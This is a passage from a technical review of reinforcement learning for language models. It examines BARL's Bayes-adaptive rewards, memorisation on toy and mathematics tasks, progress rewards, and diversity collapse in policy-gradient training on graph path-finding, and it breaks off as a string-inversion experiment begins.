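The triplet 222 is on both of BARL's lists, so training with BARL gave the policy a reason to write 222 that training with REINFORCE never did. The researchers supplied that reason when they chose the list, since neither training prompt ever rewards 222. With a list of only 000 and 111, the formula above would give a perfect score to a policy that wrote 000111 and then stopped, and that policy would fail on prompt 2 as the lookup table does.

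A fairer comparison would train REINFORCE under the same uncertainty. The trainer would draw a target triplet at random from the list, hide it from the policy and give a reward of 1 when the policy wrote it. The expected reward is again the number of different listed triplets written, divided by $n$. Ordinary REINFORCE would then maximise the same objective as BARL, though from noisier rewards, and writing 222 would raise its expected reward in the same way. The important difference in this experiment is therefore the set of tasks over which training averages. BARL provides a way to do this averaging when each actual training task has one known answer.

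It is also hard to say how far the best policy in this task adapts at all. As long as another token can still matter, every triplet written so far must have earned zero, so the feedback is always the same. A policy can therefore reach the maximum of the Bayes-adaptive objective by writing the 29-token sequence from memory, without ever checking for a reward. The experiment shows that rewarding untried candidates makes a policy try more candidates. In the tree and hidden-string tasks, the right next move does depend on the feedback.

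The other doubt is that token 2 never appears as a prompt in training, so the network has no chance to learn how to respond to it, whichever method trains it. A network might have learned a real copying mechanism for 0 and 1 and still fail to apply it to 2, and this failure would look the same as a lookup table's. BARL's network isn't trained on prompt 2 either, but the best response under its training reward is the same for every prompt, so it can succeed without having learned what prompt 2 means.

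A larger vocabulary would help to tell these explanations apart. With two training prompts, a lookup needs only two entries. With 100 tokens, one could train on 90 prompts and test on the other ten. A lookup would then need 90 entries, while copying would still need one rule, and failure on all ten new prompts would be much stronger evidence of memorisation.

### A language model can read its own attempts

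The theorems assume a Markovian policy, which has no memory beyond its current state. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so after it tries 000, the failed attempt remains in its context. It never returns to exactly the same state, because even backtracking adds text. A policy that depends only on such a state can still try 000 first, 111 second and 222 third. On this view, the limits of Markovian policies don't apply to language models.

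Zhang and colleagues reply that the context records the model's steps but not their rewards, and the posterior depends on both. This is a reasonable reply for a mathematics problem, where a checker marks the final answer and gives the model no feedback before then. The reply is weaker for the repeated-token task, because a policy that can still gain reward can infer that all its earlier triplets received none, and so can work out the posterior from the text alone.

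In *ECHO*, Nath and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some optimal adaptive policy depends only on the observable state, the current belief and the turn. This policy is Markovian once the state includes the belief. Since a suitable policy exists, they conclude that what matters is whether the training signal teaches the model to use its belief.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, go further and argue that training for language models is not Markovian enough. In board games and robotics, the state is usually a compact description of the current situation, whereas a language model works from an ever longer record of its own actions. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train versions of Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on three kinds of logic puzzle. One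 version received the history of its moves, and the other received the current state of the puzzle.

| Puzzle | History of moves | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3 | 97.1 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 2.5 | 76.1 |
| Futoshiki (a number grid with inequalities) | 0.2 | 75.0 |

The versions that received the state also did better on puzzles more complex than those in training. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' view that a lack of attention to history causes poor generalisation, because the state of a Sokoban puzzle contains everything the next move depends on, regardless of how the boxes got there. In the repeated-token task with an unknown target, the last few tokens don't contain everything that matters. A sufficient state would have to include the list of triplets already tried, so a model that drops the history loses information it needs.

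Yuan and Xie also include a small experiment in which a compact Markov state helps a policy to memorise. An agent has to enter ten correct actions in a row, and any wrong action sends it back to the start. A small network that received its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a network that received its list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The task only requires memorising one fixed combination, which is what the successful network did, so it would fail on a new one. A Markov state therefore makes learning easier but does not determine whether the learned policy generalises.

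To test their claim that the training signal is what matters, Nath and colleagues used a game in which a model has to find a secret number between 1 and 100. It asks about properties such as parity and divisibility, and another language model answers. All the questions and answers stay in its context, so it has all the evidence it needs. They trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One used GRPO, which applied a single score for the whole game to every question in it. The other used their method, ECHO, which credited each question for the share of remaining candidates it ruled out. By the end of training, the GRPO version found the number in 15.9% of games and the ECHO version in 70.1%.

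The GRPO version had the evidence in context, but that was clearly not enough. A score for the whole game gives a useless question in a successful game the same credit as the question that halved the candidates. REINFORCE has the same problem on the repeated-token task. For ECHO, though, the researchers had to supply the candidates, as with BARL's list. ECHO's reward can be calculated exactly only because the secret is one of a known set of numbers and each answer rules some of them out.

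Prompting a larger model to write out its reasoning did not match the results of this training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, solved 25.3% of the evaluation games when its instructions made it reason in writing on nearly every turn. The small model trained with ECHO solved 45.3% and wrote out its reasoning on only 0.9% of turns. Its adaptation showed in the questions it chose. Evidently, a model can adapt to evidence with almost no written reflection.

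In this game, the evidence comes from outside the model. Nath and colleagues point out that when BARL trains language models, it updates its belief within a single stretch of reasoning, where nothing from outside confirms or refutes a step. The model has to use its own judgement in place of the missing reward, and that judgement can be wrong. The hidden string of ten bits gives a rough idea of how much such errors matter. An agent that reads every bit correctly always wins. If it misreads one bit in ten, it has to get nine readings right in a row and wins with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%, which is still about 200 times the chance of an agent that ignores the evidence. If it misreads half the bits, its readings carry no information and its chance falls to one in 512, the same as if it ignored the evidence.

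## Mathematics problems with BARL: an answer-only policy and a method that weighs several candidate answers

After the repeated-token task, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same kind of memorisation in a language model trained on mathematics problems. They ran GRPO for several epochs (full passes through the training set) and limited each answer to 32 tokens, about two dozen English words. A comparison run allowed 1,024 tokens. The 32-token run eventually reached the same training accuracy, but by then the model had stopped reasoning and gave answers directly. It did poorly in evaluation.

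This is memorisation in the simplest sense, a lookup from prompt to answer. If the model had learned to do the calculations without writing them down, that skill should have carried over to new problems of the same kind. The run also confirms in a real language model that a policy can earn full training reward without reflecting, which Theorem 4.1 shows only to be possible in theory.

Repeated passes matter because reinforcement learning never shows the model the stored answer, so the model has to guess it first. Suppose it guesses the answer to a problem correctly 1% of the time without any working. A group of eight samples then contains a correct guess about 8% of the time, so one pass would usually teach it nothing about that problem. Over 20 passes it makes 160 guesses, and the chance that at least one is right rises to 80%. When a guess is right, GRPO reinforces it strongly, and the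 next correct one comes sooner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with fewer than two passes, had far fewer chances to learn answers this way.

### What the token limit does

The 32-token limit leaves the model little room to reason, so the run doesn't show that GRPO favours lookup over reasoning when both are available. The working for the sum of the primes below 20 just about fits, but the working for a problem with several steps does not, and an answer cut off before its final number gets no reward. If seven of eight samples start to work through a problem and run out of tokens while the eighth guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update then makes written working less likely, even if every line of it was right.

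The model may therefore have performed poorly in the evaluation because it lost the ability to reason, or because it can still reason but had too few tokens to do so. Testing the same model with 1,024 tokens would help to distinguish these explanations, as would testing the starting model with only 32.

The more important unknown is how much the 1,024-token run memorised. It reached the same training accuracy while still writing out its reasoning, but a model can do that and still rely on a stored answer. One could test this by cutting off the reasoning and asking for the answer immediately. If accuracy stayed high on training problems but fell on new ones, this run would have stored answers too.

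### Rewarding progress

An ordinary verifiable reward gives the whole answer one score. Nath and colleagues prove that if steps of different value can occur in episodes with the same total return, any formula that computes credit from that total alone will have some error. For example, a correct answer might contain one step that raised the chance of success by 0.3 and another that lowered it by 0.1. Both steps get the same credit, and the best single value, 0.1, is wrong by 0.2 for each.

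A progress reward scores each step separately. After each step, the trainer measures how likely the model would be to give the correct answer if it stopped reasoning there. The step's reward is the change in that probability. If the probability goes from 0.3 to 0.1 and then to 0.9, the two steps earn −0.2 and +0.8.

These rewards add up to 0.6, the final probability minus the initial one. The total for any route is also the difference between its final and initial probabilities, because the intermediate values cancel. So if the probability is always measured the same way, a progress reward changes which steps get credit but not which complete answers score best. A policy that recalls the correct answer at once still gets the highest possible total. This makes the progress reward a useful baseline for BARL, which also scores individual steps but has a different objective.

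### How BARL scores a step

BARL also gives credit for progress towards answers that might have been right. For a language model it works as follows.

1. The model samples several solutions to the problem, and the trainer extracts their final answers. Each distinct answer is a hypothesis about what the problem rewards.
2. At each step, the trainer measures the model's belief in each candidate, meaning the probability that it would give that answer if it stopped there.
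3. The trainer compares the progress towards each candidate in earlier steps with the observed progress, which it measures using the stored correct answer. A large difference lowers the candidate's weight.
4. The trainer estimates how valuable the next step would be if each candidate were correct, then adds up these values using the weights.
5. The policy gradient uses the result in place of a single score for the whole answer.

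Up to a constant that makes the weights sum to one, the value of step $a_t$ is

$$\hat Q(h_t,a_t)\propto\sum_i b_i(s_t)\,\Big[\prod_{t'<t}e^{-\lambda|r_{t'}-r_i(s_{t'},a_{t'})|}\Big]\,Q_i(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $b_i$ is the model's belief in candidate $i$, $r_{t'}$ is the observed progress at an earlier step, $r_i$ is the progress towards candidate $i$ at that step, and $Q_i$ is the value of the new step if candidate $i$ is correct. The product in brackets has the same form as in the repeated-token task. The main change is that the belief, which is updated as the model writes, replaces a fixed starting weight.

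In this example, a model is asked how many ways the letters of LEVEL can be arranged. Five different letters would have 120 arrangements, but L and E each appear twice, so the correct answer is 120 divided by four, or 30. A model that accounts for only one of the repeated letters gets 60. The candidate answers are 120, 60 and 30, and the model has just written "five letters can be arranged in 120 ways". All the probabilities below are made up, and $\lambda$ is 5.

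| Candidate | Belief before the step | Belief after | Progress | Gap from observed progress | Match factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.206 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.435 |
| 30 (correct) | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.359 |

The observed progress is −0.2 because the step made the correct answer less likely. The same step made 120 more likely, so 120 fits the observed progress badly. The model assigns 120 a probability of 70%, but BARL gives it a weight of only 21%.

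The trainer can compare three possible next steps. A step's value under each candidate answer is taken to be the probability that the model gives that answer after the step.

| Next step | Probability of 120 | Probability of 60 | Probability of 30 | BARL value | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give 120 as the answer | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
| Divide by two for the repeated L | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 |
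| Divide by two twice, for L and E | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.36 | +0.75 |

If BARL used only the model's beliefs, answering 120 would score 0.67, well above the other two. The match factor lowers its score below both.

The progress reward gives the half-correct step nothing, but BARL also scores this step above the fully correct one, because 60 is still a plausible answer at this point and BARL rewards trying it. If the model takes the half-correct step, the probability of 60 rises by 0.65 while that of the correct answer stays the same, so the match factor for 60 falls to about 0.02. The weight of 30 rises to 83%, even though the model now gives 60 a probability of 85%. BARL then favours dividing by two again. Zhang and colleagues describe this behaviour as stitching strategies together and switching between them according to the outcome.

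The correct answer always has a match factor of 1, because the trainer uses that same answer to measure the observed progress. Wrong candidates lose weight as the gaps add up. BARL can therefore detect a failed approach during training, but at test time the model has to detect, without the correct answer, that 120 counts some arrangements more than once.

### When only one candidate is left

For a mathematics problem, the candidate answers come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to write the list by hand. The list therefore also depends on how unsure the model is.

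Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time. All five samples then give the same correct answer with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. When they do, BARL has a single, correct hypothesis and rewards only progress towards that answer, as the baseline does. The two methods differ on problems where the samples disagree, which become rarer as the model improves. That alone might explain a small difference between their scores.

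It also limits BARL as a safeguard against memorisation. The list of triplets stayed the same however well the policy learned its training prompts. But a language model that has memorised the answer to a training problem will give that answer in every sample. If the candidates and beliefs come from the current policy, no uncertainty remains, so there is no reward for trying something else. BARL can teach the model to explore while it is still unsure, which can make memorisation less likely to start, but BARL has no obvious way to undo a lookup the model has already learned.

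### The benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Two were Qwen models already specialised in mathematics, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The third was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. BARL used five candidate answers per problem, and the researchers ran each method with three random seeds. The scores are average accuracies, in per cent, over mathematics benchmarks that include GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

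| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL | BARL's lead over progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, 7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama, 8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 0.6 |

BARL came first on all three models. On the Qwen models, though, the progress reward alone, which uses no list of candidates, produced more than 60% of BARL's lead over GRPO. The last column shows the gain attributable to the Bayesian idea. On the Llama model, the progress reward did slightly worse than GRPO, and BARL beat GRPO by only 0.4 points.

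Three seeds are few for differences this small. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two methods across seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends about $2.5s$ on either side of the mean. For a lead of 0.7 points, the interval would exclude zero only if $s$ were below 0.28 points. BARL's lead on all three models adds a little evidence, but this would still happen one time in eight if BARL and the progress reward were equally good.

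The researchers also chose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) to report by its average score on the benchmarks. This inflates all the scores, because it favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance. If ten independent checkpoints had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would be about 0.8 points above the average. If another method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, its best would be about 1.4 points above. The difference of 0.6 points is as large as BARL's lead over the progress reward. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but choosing checkpoints on a separate set of problems would have removed it.

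### Would a better-tuned GRPO catch up?

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, illustrate how hard it is to establish gains this small. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, trained six small models in 1,668 runs, and compared methods using equal amounts of compute. They call a reward dense if it gives different steps different credit. Their main example estimates progress by sampling several continuations from points within a solution and counting how many reach the correct answer.

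After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this dense reward scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. With an equal token budget, the dense-reward method made only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and scored 14.3 points lower. With equal training time, it scored 7.8 points lower. None of the four dense-reward variants tested beat GRPO, even with equal training time.

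Those deficits don't transfer directly to BARL, because it reads off the probabilities of candidate answers, which takes much less compute than sampling whole continuations. But with five candidates and ten steps, the model still has to score 50 pairs of partial solution and answer for every solution it trains on. A comparison at equal training time would show whether BARL's extra 0.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO are worth the added compute.

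In another set of runs, Singh and colleagues gave GRPO and the dense-reward method the same number of updates and varied the weight of the dense reward. With a low weight, the dense-reward method performed about the same as GRPO. With a high weight, it lost 12.4 points, although its updates still pointed almost exactly in the direction that, according to their test, should raise accuracy. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in the low-weight runs, which is consistent with over-optimisation of the reward. Better credit for each step therefore doesn't guarantee better training. In a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no dense reward beat the average gain from ordinary GRPO, whereas the progress reward in the BARL experiments gained a point on a model of the same size.

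Their one clear success came from choosing training problems, not from scoring steps. Training on problems that the model was expected to solve about half the time raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.8 points, a gain that took 60 paired seeds to measure. Doubling GRPO's initial learning rate came within half a point of that result. Their accuracy test used only 200 problems, so it was probably noisier than the benchmarks for BARL. Even so, BARL's lead over the progress reward is small enough that ordinary tuning could plausibly produce or remove it.

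### Fewer tokens, and reflection that predicts little

BARL shortens responses more than it improves accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that it needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress reward and up to 50% fewer than GRPO. It needed over 90% fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model before this training. These savings may matter more than half a point of accuracy to anyone paying to run a model.

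A model can also give short answers by recalling memorised training answers, as the 32-token run did. But that run failed in evaluation, while BARL was at least as accurate on the benchmarks as the methods that wrote longer answers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain BARL's short answers.

The researchers also counted how often the models reflected, and found only a weak link between reflection and accuracy. This is evidence against the simple account that BARL works by making models rethink more often. They argue that BARL explores more efficiently, so the usefulness of a change of approach matters, not the number of changes. A model can write "let me check that" and then repeat the same mistake. Nath and colleagues, with BARL in mind, also warn that visible reasoning is not always faithful evidence of competence.

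The benchmarks also resemble the training data. Big-Math includes problems from GSM8K and MATH, so much of the test consists of new problems of familiar kinds. A policy that had learned a narrow set of standard methods could do well on them. The mathematics results involve no shift comparable to the new prompt in the repeated-token task, so they can't show whether BARL prevents the failure that motivated it. Testing this would require training and test problems that differ in a controlled way, for example in the method needed to solve them.

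## Finding paths in a graph: how policy gradients settle on one solution

We can rarely count the correct solutions to a mathematics problem, so it is hard to tell how many a model has lost in training. Counting is easier when the problem is to find a path through a small graph. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used such a task to study diversity collapse in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. Their policy learned to solve every training problem, then kept losing alternative solutions until it had only one path for each.

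### The path-finding task

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, which in this task run one way. The model reads a start node and a target node and writes a path, one node per token. A path is correct if every step follows an edge and the last step reaches the target. Wang and colleagues treat this task as planning without natural language, in which each node is a situation and each edge is an allowed action.

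Their main graph had 100 nodes, with an edge probability of 15%. About 20% of the pairs with a path between them went into the training set. For each pair, the researchers sampled ten paths by random walk, then fine-tuned a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the network behind today's language models) on these paths. They then trained it on the same pairs with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for anything else. They kept the remaining 80% of pairs out of both stages and used them for testing.

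The trained model chose its next node almost entirely from the current node and the target, and most of the paper's theorems assume that it uses nothing else. A training path from A through B to T therefore also teaches the model how to get from B to T, even if B and T form a test pair. To do well on the test, the model needs training paths that pass through enough of the graph.

### Imitating its own correct paths

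With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, policy-gradient training is the same as imitating the correct paths that the model has just sampled (Theorem 4.1 in the paper). Failed paths have weight 0, so only correct paths affect the loss, and each contributes $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, just as it would in supervised fine-tuning. The equivalence doesn't hold for GRPO, which subtracts a baseline and so gives failed paths negative weight.

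Further fine-tuning on the original ten paths per pair steadily lowered test accuracy, while policy-gradient training from the same starting model raised it. Since both losses have the same form, the difference must come from the paths used for training.

Wang and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned to the optimum on a fixed set of paths reproduces the frequencies in that set. If the training paths to T go from A to B eight times and from A to C twice, the model learns to choose B 80% of the time and C 20%. If no training path to T passes through node G, the loss doesn't constrain what the model does there.

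Fresh sampling can fill such gaps. When the model happens to pass through G and still reaches T, the checker marks the path correct, and the next update trains the model on a move missing from the fixed set. Because the checker has the whole graph, each correct mark also gives the model new information about the edges. The experiment doesn't include fine-tuning on a much larger fixed set, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from sampling from the current model and how much comes from having more correct paths.

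### Why the likelier path gains more

Suppose the model is at node A and has to reach node T. It can get there through B or C, but D is a dead end. The model gives B a probability of 0.6 and C and D 0.2 each.

The network computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each move, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. When a sampled move leads to a reward of 1, the policy gradient raises the sampled move's logit by one minus its probability and lowers the logit of each other move $k$ by $p_k$. A failed move leaves all the logits unchanged. The changes below are for a learning rate of 1.

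| Sampled move | Chance | Change for B | Change for C | Change for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

Each sample of C raises C more than each sample of B raises B, but B is sampled three times as often and gains three times as much on average. In general, the expected change for move $k$ is $p_k(r_k-\bar r)$, where $r_k$ is the move's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, here 0.8.

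Applying the average change once gives probabilities of 64.1% for B, 19.7% for C and 16.2% for D. Although C is a correct move and its logit went up, its probability went down because B's logit went up faster.

If training follows the average change in small steps until D has fallen to 1%, B ends at 90.3% and C at 8.7%. B was three times as likely as C at the start and is more than ten times as likely at the end, although the two moves earned the same reward throughout.

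This push towards B weakens as the policy improves, because it is proportional to the probability of a mistake. Reducing the probability of C from 8.7% to 1% in the same way would take nearly a hundred times as many updates as all the training up to that point. If B and C had started equally likely, the average change would have kept them equally likely.

### Drift after every move is correct

Now suppose D's probability has fallen to zero, leaving B at 75% and C at 25%. Every sample earns a reward of 1. Sampling B raises B's logit by 0.25 and lowers C's by the same amount. Sampling C raises C's logit by 0.75 and lowers B's by the same amount. Since B is sampled three times as often as C, the expected change in each logit is zero.

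Individual updates still move the policy. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than in real training, sampling B raises the probability of B to 83%, and sampling C lowers it to 40%. Wang and colleagues measure how uneven the policy is by the KL divergence of an even split from it. That divergence starts at 0.14 and averages 0.22 after one update. They prove more generally, in Theorem 4.3, that the expected divergence never decreases once the wrong moves have gone.

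The logits follow a random walk with no preferred direction, which tends to move them apart and make the probabilities uneven. As one move's probability approaches 100%, nearly every sample is the same and the typical step shrinks, so the policy tends to stay where it is.

The theorem proves only that the expected unevenness can't fall, not that one path gets all the probability. In the experiment, the researchers sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the different correct ones. Without a KL penalty, the count kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. Eventually the model produced only one path per pair, so on the training pairs it behaved like a lookup from prompt to path.

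### What carries over to GRPO

The random walk happens only if the reward has no baseline. *DSDR* (2026) notes that under GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct produces no update except from any KL penalty. A policy that never fails would therefore stop drifting.

The benefit of being the likelier path carries over as long as the policy makes mistakes. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38, for a total of +2.65. If B is three times as likely as C, B receives three quarters of that total on average. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the updates fairly strong when mistakes are rare. With groups of eight, they are about 2.6 times as strong as in the plain policy gradient at the same learning rate.

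Mixed groups are also noisy, since by chance they contain more of one correct answer than another, and this can break a tie. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO for 300 steps on a policy that chooses among 20 tokens, three of them correct. When the correct tokens started with odds of 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When they started out equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, the first in three runs and the other two in one run each.

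Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a collapse theorem for a similar setting. A policy chooses among $K$ good options, which all earn 1, and one bad option, which earns 0. Each option has its own logit, the learning rate is small enough, and there is no KL penalty. Under either REINFORCE or GRPO, the theorem gives, with probability 1,

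$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\max_{i\le K}\,p_i^{(t)}=1$$

so a single good option ends up with all the probability.

The proof first shows that the bad option disappears. It then uses two properties of the updates. A more likely good option gains at least as much on average as a less likely one, and the updates stay noisy until one option dominates. Together, these properties make the expected odds against the leading option shrink at every step.

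For REINFORCE without a baseline, the noise does persist, because every success moves the logits. The GRPO half of the proof requires the noise to stay above a fixed lower limit, but it calculates the noise only within mixed groups and leaves out how rare those groups become as the bad option disappears. With groups of eight, 7.7% are mixed when the policy's error rate is 1%, and only 0.08% when it is 0.01%, so the noise has no fixed lower limit.

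The conclusion may well still be right for GRPO. In the example with B, C and D, the average push would eventually give B all the probability, because D's probability never reaches zero. But the theorem describes a limit and gives no useful estimate of how long collapse takes. A real run can stop long before then, while the model still produces several solutions.

A language model also differs from this setting in that its solutions share parameters and some are more reliable than others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, bring the theory closer to language models by grouping solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that GRPO and two related methods concentrate on one such group with high probability if accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. They also report sudden late drops in accuracy in two families of language models.

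### Falling test accuracy

In the graph experiment, policy-gradient training without a KL penalty raised test accuracy at first, but once the model was producing few alternative paths, further training lowered accuracy again.

The researchers measured test accuracy with greedy decoding, so the model had one attempt at each pair. The decline therefore can't be the usual drop in pass@k, which happens when a model repeats itself on its extra attempts.

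The decline in test accuracy may come from how the model transfers what it learns. While it still wrote many paths for each training pair, those paths ran through many intermediate nodes, and the model learned how to reach the target from each of them. One path per pair runs through far fewer nodes, so updates would stop reinforcing moves elsewhere in the graph while still changing parameters that those moves depend on. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting but don't test this explanation directly. Diversity and test accuracy fell over the same period, which suggests a link but doesn't prove that one caused the other.

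### What the KL penalty preserves, and what it costs

A KL penalty, as explained earlier, preserves the reference model's relative odds between equally rewarded answers. Wang and colleagues derive a similar rule for single moves, with the fine-tuned model as the reference, or base, model. Under a penalty of strength $\beta$, training comes to rest only where every move $k$ that still has any probability satisfies

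$$q(k)\;\propto\;q_{\text{base}}(k)\,e^{p(k)/\beta}$$

Here $q(k)$ is the probability of the move and $p(k)$ is the chance that a path using it is correct. In the example with B, C and D, suppose the base model is the starting policy, B and C always lead to a correct path, and D never does. The formula then gives these probabilities.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
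| 1 | 68.7% | 22.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.001% |

B remains three times as likely as C at every penalty strength, but a strong penalty also keeps some probability on the wrong move. The experiments showed the same trade-off. A stronger penalty left the model with more paths per pair and reduced overfitting, but it also lowered training accuracy and limited how far test accuracy could rise.

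The penalty can only preserve variety the base model already has, so a model that almost never moved to C before training will still almost never do so afterwards. Dang and colleagues prove the same for REINFORCE, if training converges.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, point out that sampling can distort even the base model's proportions. If the base model writes one solution 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, 20 samples have an 88% chance of including the first but only an 18% chance of including the second. In their model, an unseen solution gets no reward, so it becomes less likely relative to the solutions that training found, with or without a penalty.

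The formula also applies when valid moves are not equally safe. Suppose the model completes 95% of its paths through B and 90% of those through C. With $\beta=0.01$, this five-percentage-point difference multiplies the odds in favour of B by $e^5$, or about 148, raising them from 3 to 1 to about 445 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed penalty strength, a large enough gap in reward still concentrates the policy on one strategy.

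Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both sides of the trade-off. They redrew the training set after fine-tuning, so that reinforcement learning included some pairs new to the model and left out some it had already learned. Without a penalty, the model learned the new pairs well but kept forgetting the ones left out. Strong penalties made it harder for the model to learn the new pairs. A penalty strength of 0.0001 gave the best balance.

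### Q-learning: giving each move its own score

Q-learning, the method behind the DQN agent in the clothing game, avoids the competition between correct moves by estimating the return of each one separately. For a move from A to B, training reduces the squared difference between the current estimate and a target, which is the reward for that step plus the highest estimate among the moves available from B. Wang and colleagues used the transformer's logits as the estimates.

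They give rewards step by step, with +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a move that doesn't follow an edge. They prove that if training keeps trying every move, each logit settles at a value that depends on two facts about the next node. The table adds nodes E and F to the example.

| Move from A to | Follows an edge | Can lead on to T | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | yes | yes | 1 |
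| D | yes | no | 0 |
| E | no | yes | 0 |
| F | no | no | −1 |

Under Q-learning, the logits of B and C both settle at 1. A sample of B moves B's logit closer to 1 and leaves C's unchanged, whereas under the policy gradient it lowers C's logit. Once both logits reach 1, the Q-learning updates stop. In the experiment, Q-learning with step rewards kept several paths per pair, matched the policy gradient in training accuracy and clearly beat it in test accuracy. It did about as well when the paths came from the base model instead of the current one. However, it learned more slowly when training included pairs that were not used in fine-tuning.

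The sampling method determines whether these equal logits produce varied paths. If 5 of 100 possible moves have a logit of 1 and the rest have 0 or −1, sampling from the ordinary softmax picks a valid move only 13% to 28% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1, which divides the logits by 0.1 first, raises this to 99.9% and keeps the five valid moves equally likely. Greedy decoding would produce only one path, however many the model has learned. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which applies a related method to language models, samples steps according to their estimated value because choosing the highest one tends to settle on a single solution.

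With only the outcome reward, Q-learning had near-zero accuracy on both training and test pairs. The reward was 1 when the model reached the target by a valid path, and 0 at every other step. An illegal jump from A to E therefore brings no immediate penalty, and its estimated value is the best estimate available from E, the same as for a legal move to E. Because the model can jump to any node without penalty, every node has the same estimated value as the best one. For a given target, all the logits except the one for moving to the target settle at the same number, and the model no longer has any information about which edges exist.

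This failure also depends on the estimate's inputs. The final reward is 0 if any earlier move was illegal, but an estimate based only on the current node and the target can't reflect that. An estimate based on the whole path could, in principle, give every continuation of an illegal path a value of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Q-learning with outcome rewards fails in general.

Some of Q-learning's higher test accuracy may come from its step rewards, which are more informative than the policy gradient's single reward for the whole path. The trainer checks each move against the list of edges and penalises the exact move that was wrong. A fairer comparison would give the policy gradient the same step rewards. That would probably improve its accuracy but not its diversity, because all valid paths would still earn the same total and nothing in the training signal would favour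 keeping more than one.

Few reasoning tasks offer such a check. A mathematical proof has no list of edges to check its steps against, unless the proof is written in a formal language. The convergence proof also requires training to try every combination of target, current node and next node repeatedly. A graph with 100 nodes has at most a million combinations, whereas for a language model the same state almost never recurs.

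The same advantage affects the results on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, and Wang and colleagues made each one a node. After fine-tuning on 50,000 paths, the model had learned some legal moves only weakly, especially rare ones, although every legal move appeared in the data. The policy gradient strengthened this learning, and Q-learning recovered almost all the legal moves, as one would expect from a method that penalises each illegal move directly. Training included all pairs of arrangements, so the experiment tests whether a model learns the rules of the puzzle, not whether it can solve new cases.

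## Inverting string functions: a sound method learned in training and dropped on harder problems

The path-finding model lost its alternative solutions while still solving its training problems. A model can also learn a sound method but use it only on problems that resemble those in training. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) studied this with a task where the model's working shows which method it used.

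### The inversion task

Each prompt contains a short Python function that turns one string of digits into another, along with a target output. It asks for several different inputs that produce that output, which is possible because the functions are many-to-one. A program checks the answer by running the function on every string the model submits. If the prompt asks for $k$ strings and the model submits $m$, the score is the number of different correct strings, up to $k$, divided by the larger of $k$ and $m$. One correct string out of two earns half the score, and adding wrong guesses beyond $k$ strings lowers it.

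Pang and Wang used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, on 18 functions, and kept six others for testing. The training targets had four to six digits, and each prompt asked for two inputs. The in-distribution test used the same format with the six held-out functions, and four other test sets were harder.

| Test set | Change from training |
|---|---|
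| More Answers | Three to six inputs instead of two |
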